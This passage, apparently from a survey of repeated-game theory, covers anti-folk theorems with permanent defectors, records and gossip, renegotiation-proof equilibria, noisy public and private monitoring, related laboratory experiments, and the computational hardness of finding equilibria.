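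An earlier version of the paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), gives a bound that applies to every equilibrium. In the running game, rational players earn an average payoff of at most 1 + 8p, where p is the probability of the most likely number of permanent defectors among the other players. If each player has a 1% chance of being a permanent defector, the bound is about 2.01 in a population of 1,000, 1.32 in one of 10,000 and 1.10 in one of 100,000.

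The folk theorem and this anti-folk theorem are consistent because they make different assumptions. Deb and colleagues assume that everyone is rational, fix the population size and then let δ approach 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow any δ but assume a large population with an unpredictable number of permanent defectors. Uncertainty about the number of defectors matters more than the number itself. If everyone knew that exactly ten players always defect, Sugaya and Wolitzky expect that patient players could still cooperate, because an eleventh defector would eventually stand out.

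In the models with voluntary separation, permanent defectors supported cooperation by giving players a reason to keep a good partner. Randomly matched players can't keep a partner, but the population can split into smaller groups. If the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size and players use contagion, the best group size is about one divided by the chance that a player is a permanent defector. If that chance is 1%, the best size is about 100. A group of 100 still has a 63% chance of containing at least one permanent defector, in which case cooperation collapses.

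Recognising partners also helps, because players can punish a permanent defector without punishing anyone else. But separate grim triggers need the very high δ in the last column of the table. Wolitzky reports that if players are much less patient than that, permanent defectors make cooperation impossible even when all players recognise each other. Each player sees only one other player's action per round, so it takes on the order of N rounds to learn who the defectors are.

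Gossip is much faster. If partners tell each other which players they know have defected, the news spreads about as quickly as contagion, and the required patience again grows only with the logarithm of the population. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a simple version in which players keep blacklists, share them before each round and defect only against people on them.

### Records and new names

Gossip is unnecessary when there is a reliable public record. Kandori's second main result is a folk theorem for communities in which players carry labels that show whether they have misbehaved. In the running game, a player who cheats could carry a bad label for the next round, when they must cooperate while their partner defects, and so get 0 instead of 3. Cheating then gains 2 and loses 3δ, so it is not worthwhile if δ ≥ 2/3, whatever the size of the population. The cheat accepts the punishment because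 defecting instead would gain only 1 and prolong the label, and the partner is willing to punish because doing so earns a payoff of 5.

A record of past play supports cooperation among strangers only if it distinguishes cheating from punishing a cheat. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, study large populations in which new players continually replace old ones and records are limited. Cooperation is possible under general conditions when a player's record can depend on what both partners did, but much less is possible when it can depend only on the player's own actions.

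In the running game, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If a player's record shows only their own actions, defecting damages the record equally in both cases. That damage must be worth at least 2 to stop players from cheating cooperators. But then nobody will defect against a known cheat to gain 1, so cheats go unpunished. The problem disappears if being exploited is sufficiently worse. For example, if an exploited cooperator gets −2 instead of 0, defecting gains 3 against a defector, and damage worth between 2 and 3 makes players cooperate with cooperators and punish cheats.

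Records also deter cheating much less when players can change their names. Newcomers must then accept worse treatment at first, as in Friedman and Resnick's online communities. In the running game, they could cooperate in their first round while established partners defect, just as labelled players do, so that a cheat gains nothing from a new name. When players sometimes make mistakes, this requirement limits average payoffs, and Wolitzky notes that the limit holds however patient the players are.

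### Networks of neighbours

In many communities, people directly observe only what their neighbours do. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who observe their neighbours' actions and can send messages to any group of neighbours, as long as everyone in the group gets the same message. It shows that the folk theorem holds for all payoff functions that satisfy the theorem's usual conditions if and only if the network is 2-connected, which means that removing any one player leaves the others connected.

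Four players in a line do not meet this condition. If the player at one end defects, only the neighbour sees it, and the other two depend entirely on that neighbour's report. The neighbour may prefer to stay silent, or may report a defection that never happened. Joining the two ends of the line to form a ring creates two routes between any two players, so no single player can block the news.

Benso's equilibrium has to deal with false reports as well as silence. Every message carries a new random number. A player who detects a lie passes on the liar's name, the round and the number attached to the false message, so others can identify and reject that message. Once all players know who defected, they punish that player and then reward those who did their part. Players must be very patient for this to work, since the punishment can start only after the news has reached everyone.

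### Fixed and random partners in the laboratory

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether people cooperate under random matching when cooperation can be sustained in equilibrium. They ran 28 sessions with 344 students, in groups of 14 or 6. Mutual cooperation paid 20 cents each, mutual defection paid 10 cents each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 30 cents while the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. As in the running game, the gain from cheating equals the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, so the same thresholds apply, 0.82 for 14 players and 0.74 for six. The continuation probability of 0.9 exceeds both, and Duffy and Ochs checked that contagion was an equilibrium for both group sizes.

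In the groups of 14, first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between fixed and random matching. With experience, subjects in fixed pairs cooperated more, and their average over all rounds was above 50%. Under random matching, cooperation fell towards zero. Smaller groups did little to prevent this. When Duffy and Ochs told subjects what their new partner had done in the previous round, cooperation still averaged less than 20%. Subjects saw only the partner's own action, and defecting in this game gained 10 cents whatever the other player did, so the information gave them no more reason to punish a defector than to cheat a cooperator.

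In another treatment, Duffy and Ochs asked subjects how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate before they would cooperate themselves. Between 50% and 79% of the subjects in each session were willing to cooperate under some condition, but on average they wanted at least eight others to cooperate too. A few subjects under random matching kept trying to restart cooperation at the start of each new game, but their number fell as the sessions went on.

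## When both players would rather forgive than punish

Fixed partners who can talk, unlike anonymous strangers, can agree to forget a breakdown and resume cooperating. Under grim trigger, both would gain by doing so, but a player who expects this has no punishment to fear. A defector then gets 5 once and 3 in every later round, which is better than a steady 3 at any δ, so the partners cannot sustain cooperation.

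Finite games have the same weakness. In the ten-round game with the option of walking away, the players cooperate for seven rounds because a defection would lead both to walk away and get 0. But once someone has defected in round seven, both would rather spend the last three rounds defecting, for 1 each, than walk away. If they expect to agree on that, nothing deters a defection in round seven or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round.

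A player who cheats can leave for a new partner without the victim's consent, but the two can make a fresh start together only if the victim agrees. A punishment can therefore survive if the victim prefers it to forgiving.

Farrell and Maskin turn this idea into a test. A continuation is what an equilibrium prescribes from some point on, given everything that has happened so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because it prescribes endless cooperation after some histories and endless defection, which is worse for both players, after others. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* and call it internal consistency.

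### A penance that pays the victim

Suppose a player who defects must cooperate in the next round while the victim defects. After this penance, both go back to cooperating. If the defector defects again during the penance, it starts over. The victim gets 5 in the penance round and would get only 3 by forgiving at once, so the victim has no reason to agree to a fresh start.

Defecting gains a player 2 now but loses them 3 in the next round, so it is not profitable if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The defector must also be willing to do the penance. Refusing brings 1 instead of 0 in this round but 0 instead of 3 in the next, so accepting is at least as good if 3δ ≥ 1, which holds whenever δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.9, the defector averages 2.7 per round from the start of the penance and the victim averages 3.2, compared with 3 each if they forgave immediately.

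Grim trigger needs only δ ≥ 1/2. The threshold here is higher because a single round of penance is a mild punishment, and a longer penance lowers it. With two rounds, the binding constraint is that the defector must be willing to complete them, which requires 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.577. The threshold falls to 1/2 if a coin toss that both players can see decides after each round of penance whether another follows. At δ = 1/2, the defector then expects a total payoff of 2 from the start of the penance, the same as from permanent defection. Farrell and Maskin (1989) confirm in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that patient players can sustain mutual cooperation for the same values of δ with the test as without it.

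Early versions of the notes that introduced renegotiation-proofness in 1983 and 1984 claimed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would not survive renegotiation. But van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible outcome above minmax with punishments that benefit the punisher.

Farrell and Maskin give a condition on the stage game for any two-player game. Patient players can sustain a pair of average payoffs if, for each player, some pair of actions holds that player below their average, even if they reply as well as possible, and gives the other player at least their own average. In the running game, the penance meets this condition for every point in the small kite, because it holds the defector to 1 and gives the victim 5, which is more than any average in the kite. *A Note on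 "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) corrects an error in one step of the proof without changing the condition.

### When punishing also hurts the punisher

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong. In Farrell and Maskin's version, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a tie gives both players 0. In the stage game's only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probabilities and get 1/3 each on average. If they took turns winning, they would get about 1/2 each. Without renegotiation, the threat of going back to random play is enough to keep them taking turns if δ is at least about 0.82.

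With renegotiation, no efficient outcome can be sustained at any δ. Suppose Ann wants to punish Bob and plays rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20% of the time. Bob can get 1/2 by always playing paper. Ann can't get more than 1/2 either, because she wins most often when Bob plays scissors, and then only if she plays rock. Whatever probabilities the punisher uses, she can't get more than the other player could get by replying well. To hold Bob close to 1/3, Ann has to randomise almost evenly, so she gets only about 1/3 too.

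Farrell and Maskin show that every continuation must therefore give the two players equal payoffs. No continuation may be worse for both players than another, so these payoffs must also be the same in every continuation. The players then have no way to reward or punish each other, so each gets 1/3, as in a single game.

Such a complete failure is rare. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that patient players have an efficient equilibrium that passes the test in generic two-player games, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs is enough to escape any exception. But Farrell and Maskin's framework lets players see the probabilities with which the other chose, as well as the chosen action. Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, give an example where this matters,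 because no efficient equilibrium passes if players see only actions. A player will randomise only between actions that are equally good overall, so the continuations must compensate for differences in today's payoffs. Some continuations may then be worse for both players than others.

More often, renegotiation rules out some threats and leaves milder ones. In Abreu's market game, two firms earn 10 each by producing low output. The threat that both will flood the market for one round fails the test because both would get −15. The threat to hold a deviator to 0 forever fails too, because the punishing firm would get 7 instead of 10. A penance that works is one round in which the deviator produces low output and gets 3, while the other firm produces medium output and gets 15. The deviator gains 5 by cheating and loses 7 during the penance, so the threat deters cheating if δ ≥ 5/7. Without renegotiation,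 the harshest threat requires only δ ≥ 8/15.

Renegotiation can also limit how unequally partners share their gains. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that choose any output they like and could together earn a monopoly profit of 1. The folk theorem allows every division of this profit that gives both something. With renegotiation, each firm must get more than 1/9. To hold a rival to 1/9, a firm must produce a third more than a monopolist would, which lowers its own profit to 8/9. A firm that gets more than 8/9 from collusion would therefore rather forgive than punish. If the firms compete on price instead, each must get more than about 0.318 of the monopoly profit.

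### Which objections to a punishment are credible

The test is lenient in that permanent mutual defection passes it. That equilibrium has only one continuation, so there is nothing better to switch to within it. But two patient players who could talk would presumably want to switch to a different equilibrium.

So Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger test, which rejects an equilibrium if any of its continuations is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ near 1, exactly the efficient payoffs pass this test. But in the market where firms compete on price, no equilibrium passes when δ is near 1. Bernheim and Ray avoid this problem with a definition that always has a solution. Under their definition, players may resist switching to a better equilibrium if a chain of similar objections leads from that equilibrium back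 to the original one.

Ray's lecture notes on renegotiation describe a further difficulty. Some sets of continuations pass the weak test even though players who expected to choose from the set tomorrow could sustain something better for both of them today. Players who noticed this would no longer accept the original set. So even the requirement that an equilibrium be consistent with itself is hard to state satisfactorily.

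A different view is that a punishment may hurt both players as long as it is no harsher than necessary. *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) develops this view for symmetric games, assuming that both players have equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a continuation only if there is another self-enforcing agreement under which no player would receive so little after any history. Someone who demands forgiveness must therefore consider the punishments that the replacement agreement would need.

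Grim trigger fails this test as well. At δ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection followed by cooperation are enough to deter defection, and no player's average ever falls below 2.62. A player who faces permanent defection, worth 1 per round, can point to that agreement. But the same player can't demand immediate forgiveness as a rule, because a punishment worth more than about 2.78 would no longer deter anyone. Farrell and Maskin's test, by contrast, rejects any spell of mutual defection that precedes a return to cooperation, since both players would rather skip it. Abreu and colleagues show that under modest assumptions, if players see each other's actions, the solutions treat both players alike after every history, which excludes a penance that rewards the victim.

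In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, Pearce had argued more generally that the past must affect what players expect and which statements they believe. The game that remains after a defection is the same as before it, so players who ignored the past could not punish anyone. Any theory of renegotiation must therefore let history matter, but the theories disagree about how much.

Safronov and Strulovici make negotiation part of the game. After each round, one randomly chosen player may get a chance to propose a new plan, and the other accepts or rejects it. The players carry out any plan they agree on. Even so, they may not escape a punishment that hurts both, because the response to a proposal can depend on who made it.

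Suppose Ann and Bob are defecting in every round and get 1 each. Ann proposes that they cooperate again, which would give Bob 3 per round if he accepted. But if the custom is that Ann must do a round of penance whenever Bob rejects her proposal, he gets 5 during the penance and 3 per round afterwards by rejecting it, so he does. Ann foresees this and makes no proposal if the penance would leave her worse off than continued defection, which a longer penance can ensure. The same custom in reverse keeps Bob from proposing, so they continue to defect even though both would prefer to cooperate and either could propose it.

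With proposals of this kind, Safronov and Strulovici find that renegotiation has no effect on the folk theorem in the prisoner's dilemma, so even inefficient outcomes remain possible. Renegotiation matters more when the players' interests are more closely aligned. If one outcome is best for both, either player will accept a proposal to move there, because rejecting it can't lead to anything better.

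### Talking after a betrayal in the laboratory

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested whether talk after a defection undermines cooperation. Their 346 subjects at Case Western Reserve University played two linked games with the same opponent, choosing a low, medium or high price in each. In the first game, each player got 60 points if both chose high, but a player who chose medium against high got 114 while the other lost 24. In the second game, each player got 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low, and each of these outcomes was an equilibrium.

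Cheating in the first game gained 54 points. The only punishment that could outweigh this gain was a switch from high to low prices in the second game, which lost both players 90 points. No punishment could favour the victim, as a penance would. If the players could talk between the two games, they should therefore always agree on high prices in the second, and this should remove the threat that supported high prices in the first.

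Subjects played the pair of games up to twenty times, with a new opponent each time. By the tenth time, without communication, only 4% chose the high price in the first game. Some subjects could then chat before the first game, and others could also chat between the two games. With one chat, cooperation rose at once, declined for several rounds and recovered to 72% by the end. With two chats, cooperation was even more common and never declined.

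The extra chat did make subjects more forgiving. Among those whose opponent had broken an agreement to choose high prices, 65% still chose the high price in the second game, compared with 45% of those who could not talk at that point. In 89% of conversations after one player had cheated, someone proposed high prices for the second game. Subjects rarely broke agreements, even though those who did so towards the end earned about 35 points more on average than those who kept them.

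Cooper and Kühn attribute this to subjects using the second chat to tell cheats off, which 73% of the victims did. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A reproach costs the victim nothing, and victims can condemn the betrayal even if both players then choose high prices.

The evidence that reproaches deter cheating is indirect. Of the 76 subjects with two chats, 56 never received a reproach, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 broke about half of theirs, and did so just as often after a reproach as before. So if reproaches deterred anyone, it was the subjects who never received one. Cooper and Kühn infer that these subjects feared being reproached, partly because they were quick to reproach others.

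Experiments with fixed messages fit this explanation. In a follow-up, Cooper and Kühn let subjects announce their intended price between the two games but not write freely, and cooperation did not change. Ola Andersson and Erik Wengström found in 2010 that renegotiation lowered cooperation in a similar experiment with limited messages. Cooper and Kühn also doubt that reproaches would work as well between companies, where managers may feel little obligation to a competitor and may not think it wrong to break a secret price agreement.

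## When a bad result may not be anyone's fault

So far, players could mostly see what their partners did. Suppose now that Ann and Bob play the running prisoner's dilemma but see only whether their joint project succeeds. It fails with probability 0.1 if both cooperate, 0.4 if one defects and 0.7 if both do. The payoffs in the table are now averages over the project's success and failure. A player's actual payoff in a round depends only on the result and the player's own action, so it gives no further information about what the partner did.

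If both players cooperate in equilibrium, they both know that every failure is bad luck. But if they ignored failures for that reason, either could defect without consequences. They therefore have to react to failures, even though the reaction harms two people who did nothing wrong.

### The cost of punishing bad luck

In one version of grim trigger, players defect forever after the first failure, so cooperation lasts only ten rounds on average. This is worse for more patient players, because they care more about the long stretch of defection that follows. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a more tolerant version, in which a random draw that both partners can see decides whether they keep cooperating after a failure or defect forever.

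How tolerant can they be? Let p be the chance of failure if both cooperate, q the chance if one defects, and g the gain from defecting. Let v be the partners' average payoff, and L the amount by which their expected future average falls after a failure. Defecting gains g in this round and makes the loss of L more likely by q − p, so the mildest punishment that deters it satisfies

(1 − δ)g = δ(q − p)L.

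Partners who both cooperate still suffer the loss with probability p, which gives

v = (1 − δ) × 3 + δ(v − pL).

Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by 1 − δ leaves

v = 3 − g × p/(q − p).

In the running game this is 3 − 2 × 0.1/0.3, or about 2.33. The value does not depend on the discount factor, because more patient partners can forgive more failures but lose more from each breakdown, and the two effects cancel exactly.

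| δ | Average if every failure ends cooperation | Share of failures that must end it | Average with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 56% | 2.33 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 5% | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.02 | 0.5% | 2.33 |

If δ is below 5/6, even ending cooperation after every failure does not deter defection. Once δ is above that threshold, only better information raises the partners' average payoff, which would be about 2.95 if honest partners failed 1% of the time instead of 10%.

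Wolitzky notes that no equilibrium in which both players always choose the same action does better than this. Such punishments also hurt both partners at once, so partners who could renegotiate would want to skip them.

### A bound that holds at every δ

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found a game in which every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by at least a fixed amount, even if it treats the partners differently. Two partners each choose how much effort to put in. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. A success is worth 1 to each partner, and each partner's effort costs them a multiple of its square, here 2.8.

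If the game is played once, each partner chooses an effort of 0.179 and gets 0.268. If both chose 0.357, each would get 0.357, the highest equal payoff possible. But when the game is repeated, the two partners' average payoff is at most 0.30 in every equilibrium, for any δ below 1. Every efficient outcome, even an unequal one, gives them an average of at least 0.301, so no equilibrium is efficient.

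In the best equilibrium, each partner puts in an effort of 0.5, which guarantees success, and if the project ever fails, both go back to 0.179 forever. Since the project can't fail unless someone shirks, they never carry out the punishment, but they lose payoff by working harder than is efficient. Even this arrangement requires δ to be at least about 0.98. They would do much worse with the efficient effort, because the project would then fail 29% of the time. Symmetric punishments harsh enough to prevent shirking would lower each partner's payoff by 0.286 per round to 0.071, less than in a single game.

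The result changes if the partners don't discount the future at all. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, showed that players who care only about their long-run average can sustain efficient play. They can use a test so lenient that honest partners set off only a limited number of false alarms, which don't affect an average over infinitely many rounds. Someone who shirks often enough to raise their own average still fails the test. The best equal payoff is at most 0.30 for every δ below 1, however close to 1, but it is 0.357 without discounting.

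### Moving payoff between players instead of destroying it

Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership game is inefficient because neither partner can see the other's effort. If only one side's behaviour is hidden, as when an employer pays a visible wage for unobserved work, the employer can keep what the worker loses after a bad result and return it after a good one. When both partners' efforts are hidden, both must lose after a failure and gain after a success. Their average payoff must therefore be below the efficient level, because otherwise they could not both gain at once.

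This suggests how Ann and Bob could improve on 2.33 in the running game. Suppose it is Ann's turn to defect and Bob's to cooperate. The project then fails with probability 0.4, and Bob would raise that to 0.7 by defecting too. After a failure, they can give Ann more of the later turns as the defector, so that she gains what Bob loses. If they are very patient, they can get close to the 2.5 they would average by taking turns, but this is still well short of 3.

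*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which noise does not prevent efficiency. The main one is that the players have combinations of actions from which a deviation by one player always produces different odds of public results than a deviation by another. Patient players can then sustain any feasible payoffs above minmax. Mutual cooperation on a joint project is not such a combination, because the chance of failure rises to 0.4 whether Ann or Bob defects.

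Now suppose each partner has a separate task with a result that both can see. Each task fails with probability 0.1 if its owner cooperates and 0.4 if its owner defects. If Ann defects, only her task becomes more likely to fail, so the results are evidence of who defected. Wolitzky shows how the partners can use this if they can pay each other. In the running game, whoever's task fails pays the other 2/0.3, or about 6.67. Defecting gains 2 but raises the expected payment by 0.3 × 6.67 = 2, so it brings no net gain. On average each partner receives as much as they pay, so both get the full 3. They are willing to pay if refusing leads to permanent defection and δ is at least about 0.77.

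Patient partners can manage without money if the one whose task failed gets slightly less in future and the other slightly more. They must aim for a little less than 3 each, to leave room for these shifts. But the more patient they are, the smaller the shift needed to deter a deviation, and the closer they can get to 3. An *Erratum* to the 1994 paper, which repairs one step of the proof, states the general principle. Suppose some system of rewards and punishments makes players follow a given combination of actions and, for every pair of players, the results distinguish one player's deviations from the other's. Then a system that only moves payoff between players is enough.

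### Why checking more often can hurt

Seeing results more often lets partners react sooner, but whether this helps them cooperate depends on the kind of news that arrives, as Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991.

Suppose the partners are waiting for a breakthrough. In each round, the chance that they fail to get one is 10% if both cooperate and 40% if one defects. If every round is split in two, so that they check and react twice as often, the chance of no breakthrough in a half-round is 32% if both cooperate and 63% if one defects. Because half-rounds without a breakthrough are so common even when both cooperate, the loss from symmetric punishments is now 2 × 0.316/0.316 = 2, which is everything the partners could gain by cooperating.

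The partners do better when the events they watch for are bad news, such as accidents. With the same probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 per round, splitting the rounds lowers the loss from 0.67 to 0.59. Their average payoff rises towards 2.48 as they check more and more often.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also found that partners can gain by learning their results later. Suppose Ann and Bob see the results of two rounds together and punish only if both projects failed. One punishment then deters defection in both rounds, and they lose 0.67 once every two rounds instead of every round. Very patient partners would average about 2.67 per round. This would not work if they saw each result immediately, because after a success in the first round either could defect in the second without risking punishment.

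Many signals, such as market prices, change gradually. Suppose a defection lowers the result of a full round by one standard deviation of the noise. If the partners punish the worst 10% of results, they punish a defector 39% of the time, about as often as in the running example. In a round a hundredth as long, the effect of a defection is a hundred times smaller, but the noise is only ten times smaller, so the same rule punishes a defector only 11.9% of the time. For cooperation to be worth anything, the partners would have to punish only results so bad that they occur in fewer than one in 200 billion of these short rounds when everyone is honest. Such a remote threat deters only players with almost unlimited patience.

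Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that two firms selling the same good cannot collude if they observe only a noisy price of this kind and can change their output very quickly. The price falls in the same way whichever firm produces too much, so it doesn't show which one cheated. Gradual noise alone need not prevent cooperation, though. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, prove that a folk theorem can hold even when players act continuously and see a signal with the same kind of noise. Rahman (2014), in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*, adds a mediator who has players secretly monitor each other and rewards or punishes them only at the end of long blocks of time. Patient players can then come close to an efficient outcome however often they act.

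Sugaya and Wolitzky showed in 2023 that cooperation generally depends on the discount rate, 1 − δ, relative to how easily players can detect deviations. If this ratio is large, players behave almost as if they played only once. If it is small and the signals are suitable, they can sustain any payoffs better than those of a stage equilibrium. In the example with gradual noise, faster play alone does not change the ratio. When rounds are a hundred times shorter, players discount a hundred times less between rounds, but each round also gives them a hundredth of the information.

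### Groups too large to notice one member

In a large group, even a public signal may reveal almost nothing about any one member. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this with differential privacy, a concept from computer science that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. In its simplest form, the measure is the most that one player can change the probability of any public event. Call it γ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then in every round of every equilibrium, no player could gain more than

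γ × δ/(1 − δ)

by switching to the best action for that round alone. The proof is short. A deviation changes the probabilities of future events by at most γ, and the future is worth at most δ/(1 − δ), so a player who deviates can't lose more than the product of the two.

Suppose each of 10,000 players plays the running game against all the others and receives the average payoff. After each round, they learn what share of them cooperated, with a random error whose standard deviation is ten percentage points. One player can change the probability of any announcement by at most 0.0004. At δ = 0.9 and with payoffs between 0 and 5, the bound is 5 × 0.0004 × 9 = 0.018. Cooperating always lowers a player's payoff for that round by at least 1, so no player cooperates with probability above 2% in any round. For anyone to cooperate all the time, δ would have to be at least about 0.998.

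Unlike randomly matched strangers, these players all have the same information, but they have too little of it. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study how much information a group needs. If nobody makes mistakes, one public warning light that comes on whenever anyone defects is enough for a group of any size. But if each player has a 1% chance of defecting by accident in each round, the light comes on in about 10% of rounds in a group of ten and 63% in a group of a hundred. With the gains and losses of the running game, collective punishment becomes useless at about 70 members because it destroys all the value that cooperation adds.

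Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, at a given level of patience, the amount of information needed for cooperation grows in proportion to the size of the group. How the group uses the information also matters. If everyone's payoffs rise and fall together, as in a price war, the patience needed for cooperation grows exponentially with the number of players. Random audits of individuals, with penalties only for those who fail, require far less patience and make nearly the best possible use of limited information. The Quebec maple syrup cartel, with more than 7,000 producers, works in a similar way. It monitors each member's sales and can search rule-breakers' premises, seize their syrup and fine them.

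### When each player sees something different

A public signal also lets players change their behaviour at the same time. Mailath and Morris's *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* contrasts this with private monitoring, where each player sees a signal that the others do not.

Suppose Ann gets a private signal that Bob may have defected. In a cooperative equilibrium he did not, so she concludes that the signal is wrong. If the signal were public, she would punish him anyway, because she would expect him to start defecting too. Since it is private, Bob doesn't know what she saw, so she expects him to keep cooperating. If she defects, he may notice and retaliate, so a patient Ann would rather ignore the signal. But then Bob can defect without fear of punishment.

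Takuo Sugaya nevertheless proved a folk theorem for private monitoring in 2022. In his proof, as *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the players judge each other over long review phases and communicate through their choice of actions to coordinate punishments. Earlier solutions let players talk, or assumed that their private signals were almost perfect. In another approach, belief-free equilibrium, a player's best choices do not depend on what the partner has seen, so the player does not need to guess it.

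Most of these proofs show that suitable strategies exist without giving players a practical procedure. Capitaine and colleagues construct one for a simpler problem, in which players see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. Suppose Ann and Bob want average payoffs of 3.5 and 2.25, and agree that Bob always cooperates while Ann defects at random in a quarter of the rounds. Bob can't tell from a single defection whether Ann is breaking the agreement, so he has to test whether she defects too often.

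One of their methods divides play into blocks. In a block of 100 rounds, Bob expects 25 defections and could decide to defect forever if he counts 39 or more. Ann would fail this test in about one block in 700 if she kept to the agreement, and in about 99% of blocks if she defected half the time. With a suitable test and enough patience, the threat deters every kind of deviation and is subgame perfect. But the game goes on forever, and even an honest Ann would probably fail at least once in the first thousand blocks.

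The other method limits the chance of a false punishment over the whole game. Bob imagines starting with one unit of money and betting in every round that Ann is defecting too often, at odds that would be fair if she were honest. He punishes her only if his imaginary fortune reaches 100. The chance that an honest Ann ever triggers this is at most 1%, however long they play. If she always defects too often, Bob will detect it within a finite number of rounds on average. But the resulting equilibrium is not subgame perfect, and it deters only players who deviate in the same way in every round. Ann might still gain by defecting more often after a run of results has made Bob's fortune small.

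With either method, sufficiently patient players can get close to any feasible payoffs above minmax. Bob may be wrong about whether Ann broke the agreement, but he can always tell which one of them a failure is evidence against.

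## Three players and the difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Players who see every action perfectly still have to find an equilibrium before they can play it. Finding the hazing period that lowers payoffs least is hard only if the payoffs are enormous numbers. When the same players stay together, finding even one equilibrium of a repeated game is easy for two players but can be hard for three or more, even if all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1.

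### Why two players have it easy

To hold Bob to his minmax payoff, Ann ignores her own payoffs and makes his as low as she can. She is in effect playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time.

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses this to compute equilibria of repeated two-player games in which players care about their long-run average payoff. The method solves one zero-sum game per player to find that player's minmax payoff and the opponent's strategy that enforces it. It then picks average payoffs that give both players at least their minmax payoffs, and constructs strategies that rotate through outcomes producing those averages and punish any player who deviates. In the running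 example, the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minmax payoff is 1, and steady cooperation gives each player 3.

In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, Munoz de Cote and Littman extend the method to games in which each round is itself a series of moves. They look for the pair of equilibrium payoffs that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over minmax. In the running game, that pair is again (3, 3).

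Nobody knows a comparably fast algorithm for two-player games played only once. Repetition therefore seemed to make equilibria easier to find as well as more numerous, since an algorithm can compute whichever one takes the least work.

### NP-hard and PPAD-hard problems

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. One example is finding the least costly hazing period. Another is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the nodes of a network so that no two linked nodes have the same colour, which can be very hard for large networks.

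Finding an equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. Computer scientists classify it using a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle has a huge collection of nodes, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given a node where a line begins, the task is to find another node where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the line from the given node has to stop somewhere.

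The difficulty is that the puzzle supplies only two short programs, one that computes the next node and one that computes the previous node, instead of a list of the nodes. If each node's name has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ nodes, and following the line could take longer than anyone can wait. PPAD is the class of problems that a computer can quickly translate into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

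Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game played once is PPAD-hard. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) explains that this is strong evidence the problem is intractable, because PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms under certain cryptographic assumptions.

### Two guards and a third player

With three players, punishment is no longer a two-player zero-sum game, because the punishers have to randomise separately. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, analyse games like this one. Cal wants to leave a building with two doors, and gets 1 for escaping and 0 for being stopped. Ann and Bob can stop Cal only if both are at the door Cal chooses.

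If Ann and Bob could secretly toss one coin and go to the same door, Cal would escape half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, they are both at Cal's door only a quarter of the time, so Cal escapes with probability 3/4. No other pair of independent strategies does better. The standard definition of the minmax payoff has the punishers randomise independently, so Cal's is 3/4. The chance that they meet at a door is a product of two probabilities, one chosen by each guard, and linear programming cannot handle such products.

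Borgs, Chayes and colleagues prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that a third player's minmax payoff is NP-hard even to approximate. Their proof turns the colouring problem into a game. Ann and Bob each name a node of a network and a colour for it. Cal picks one of them and guesses which node that player named. Cal gets 1 if the guess is right, or if Ann and Bob give the same node two colours or two linked nodes the same colour. Otherwise Cal gets 0.

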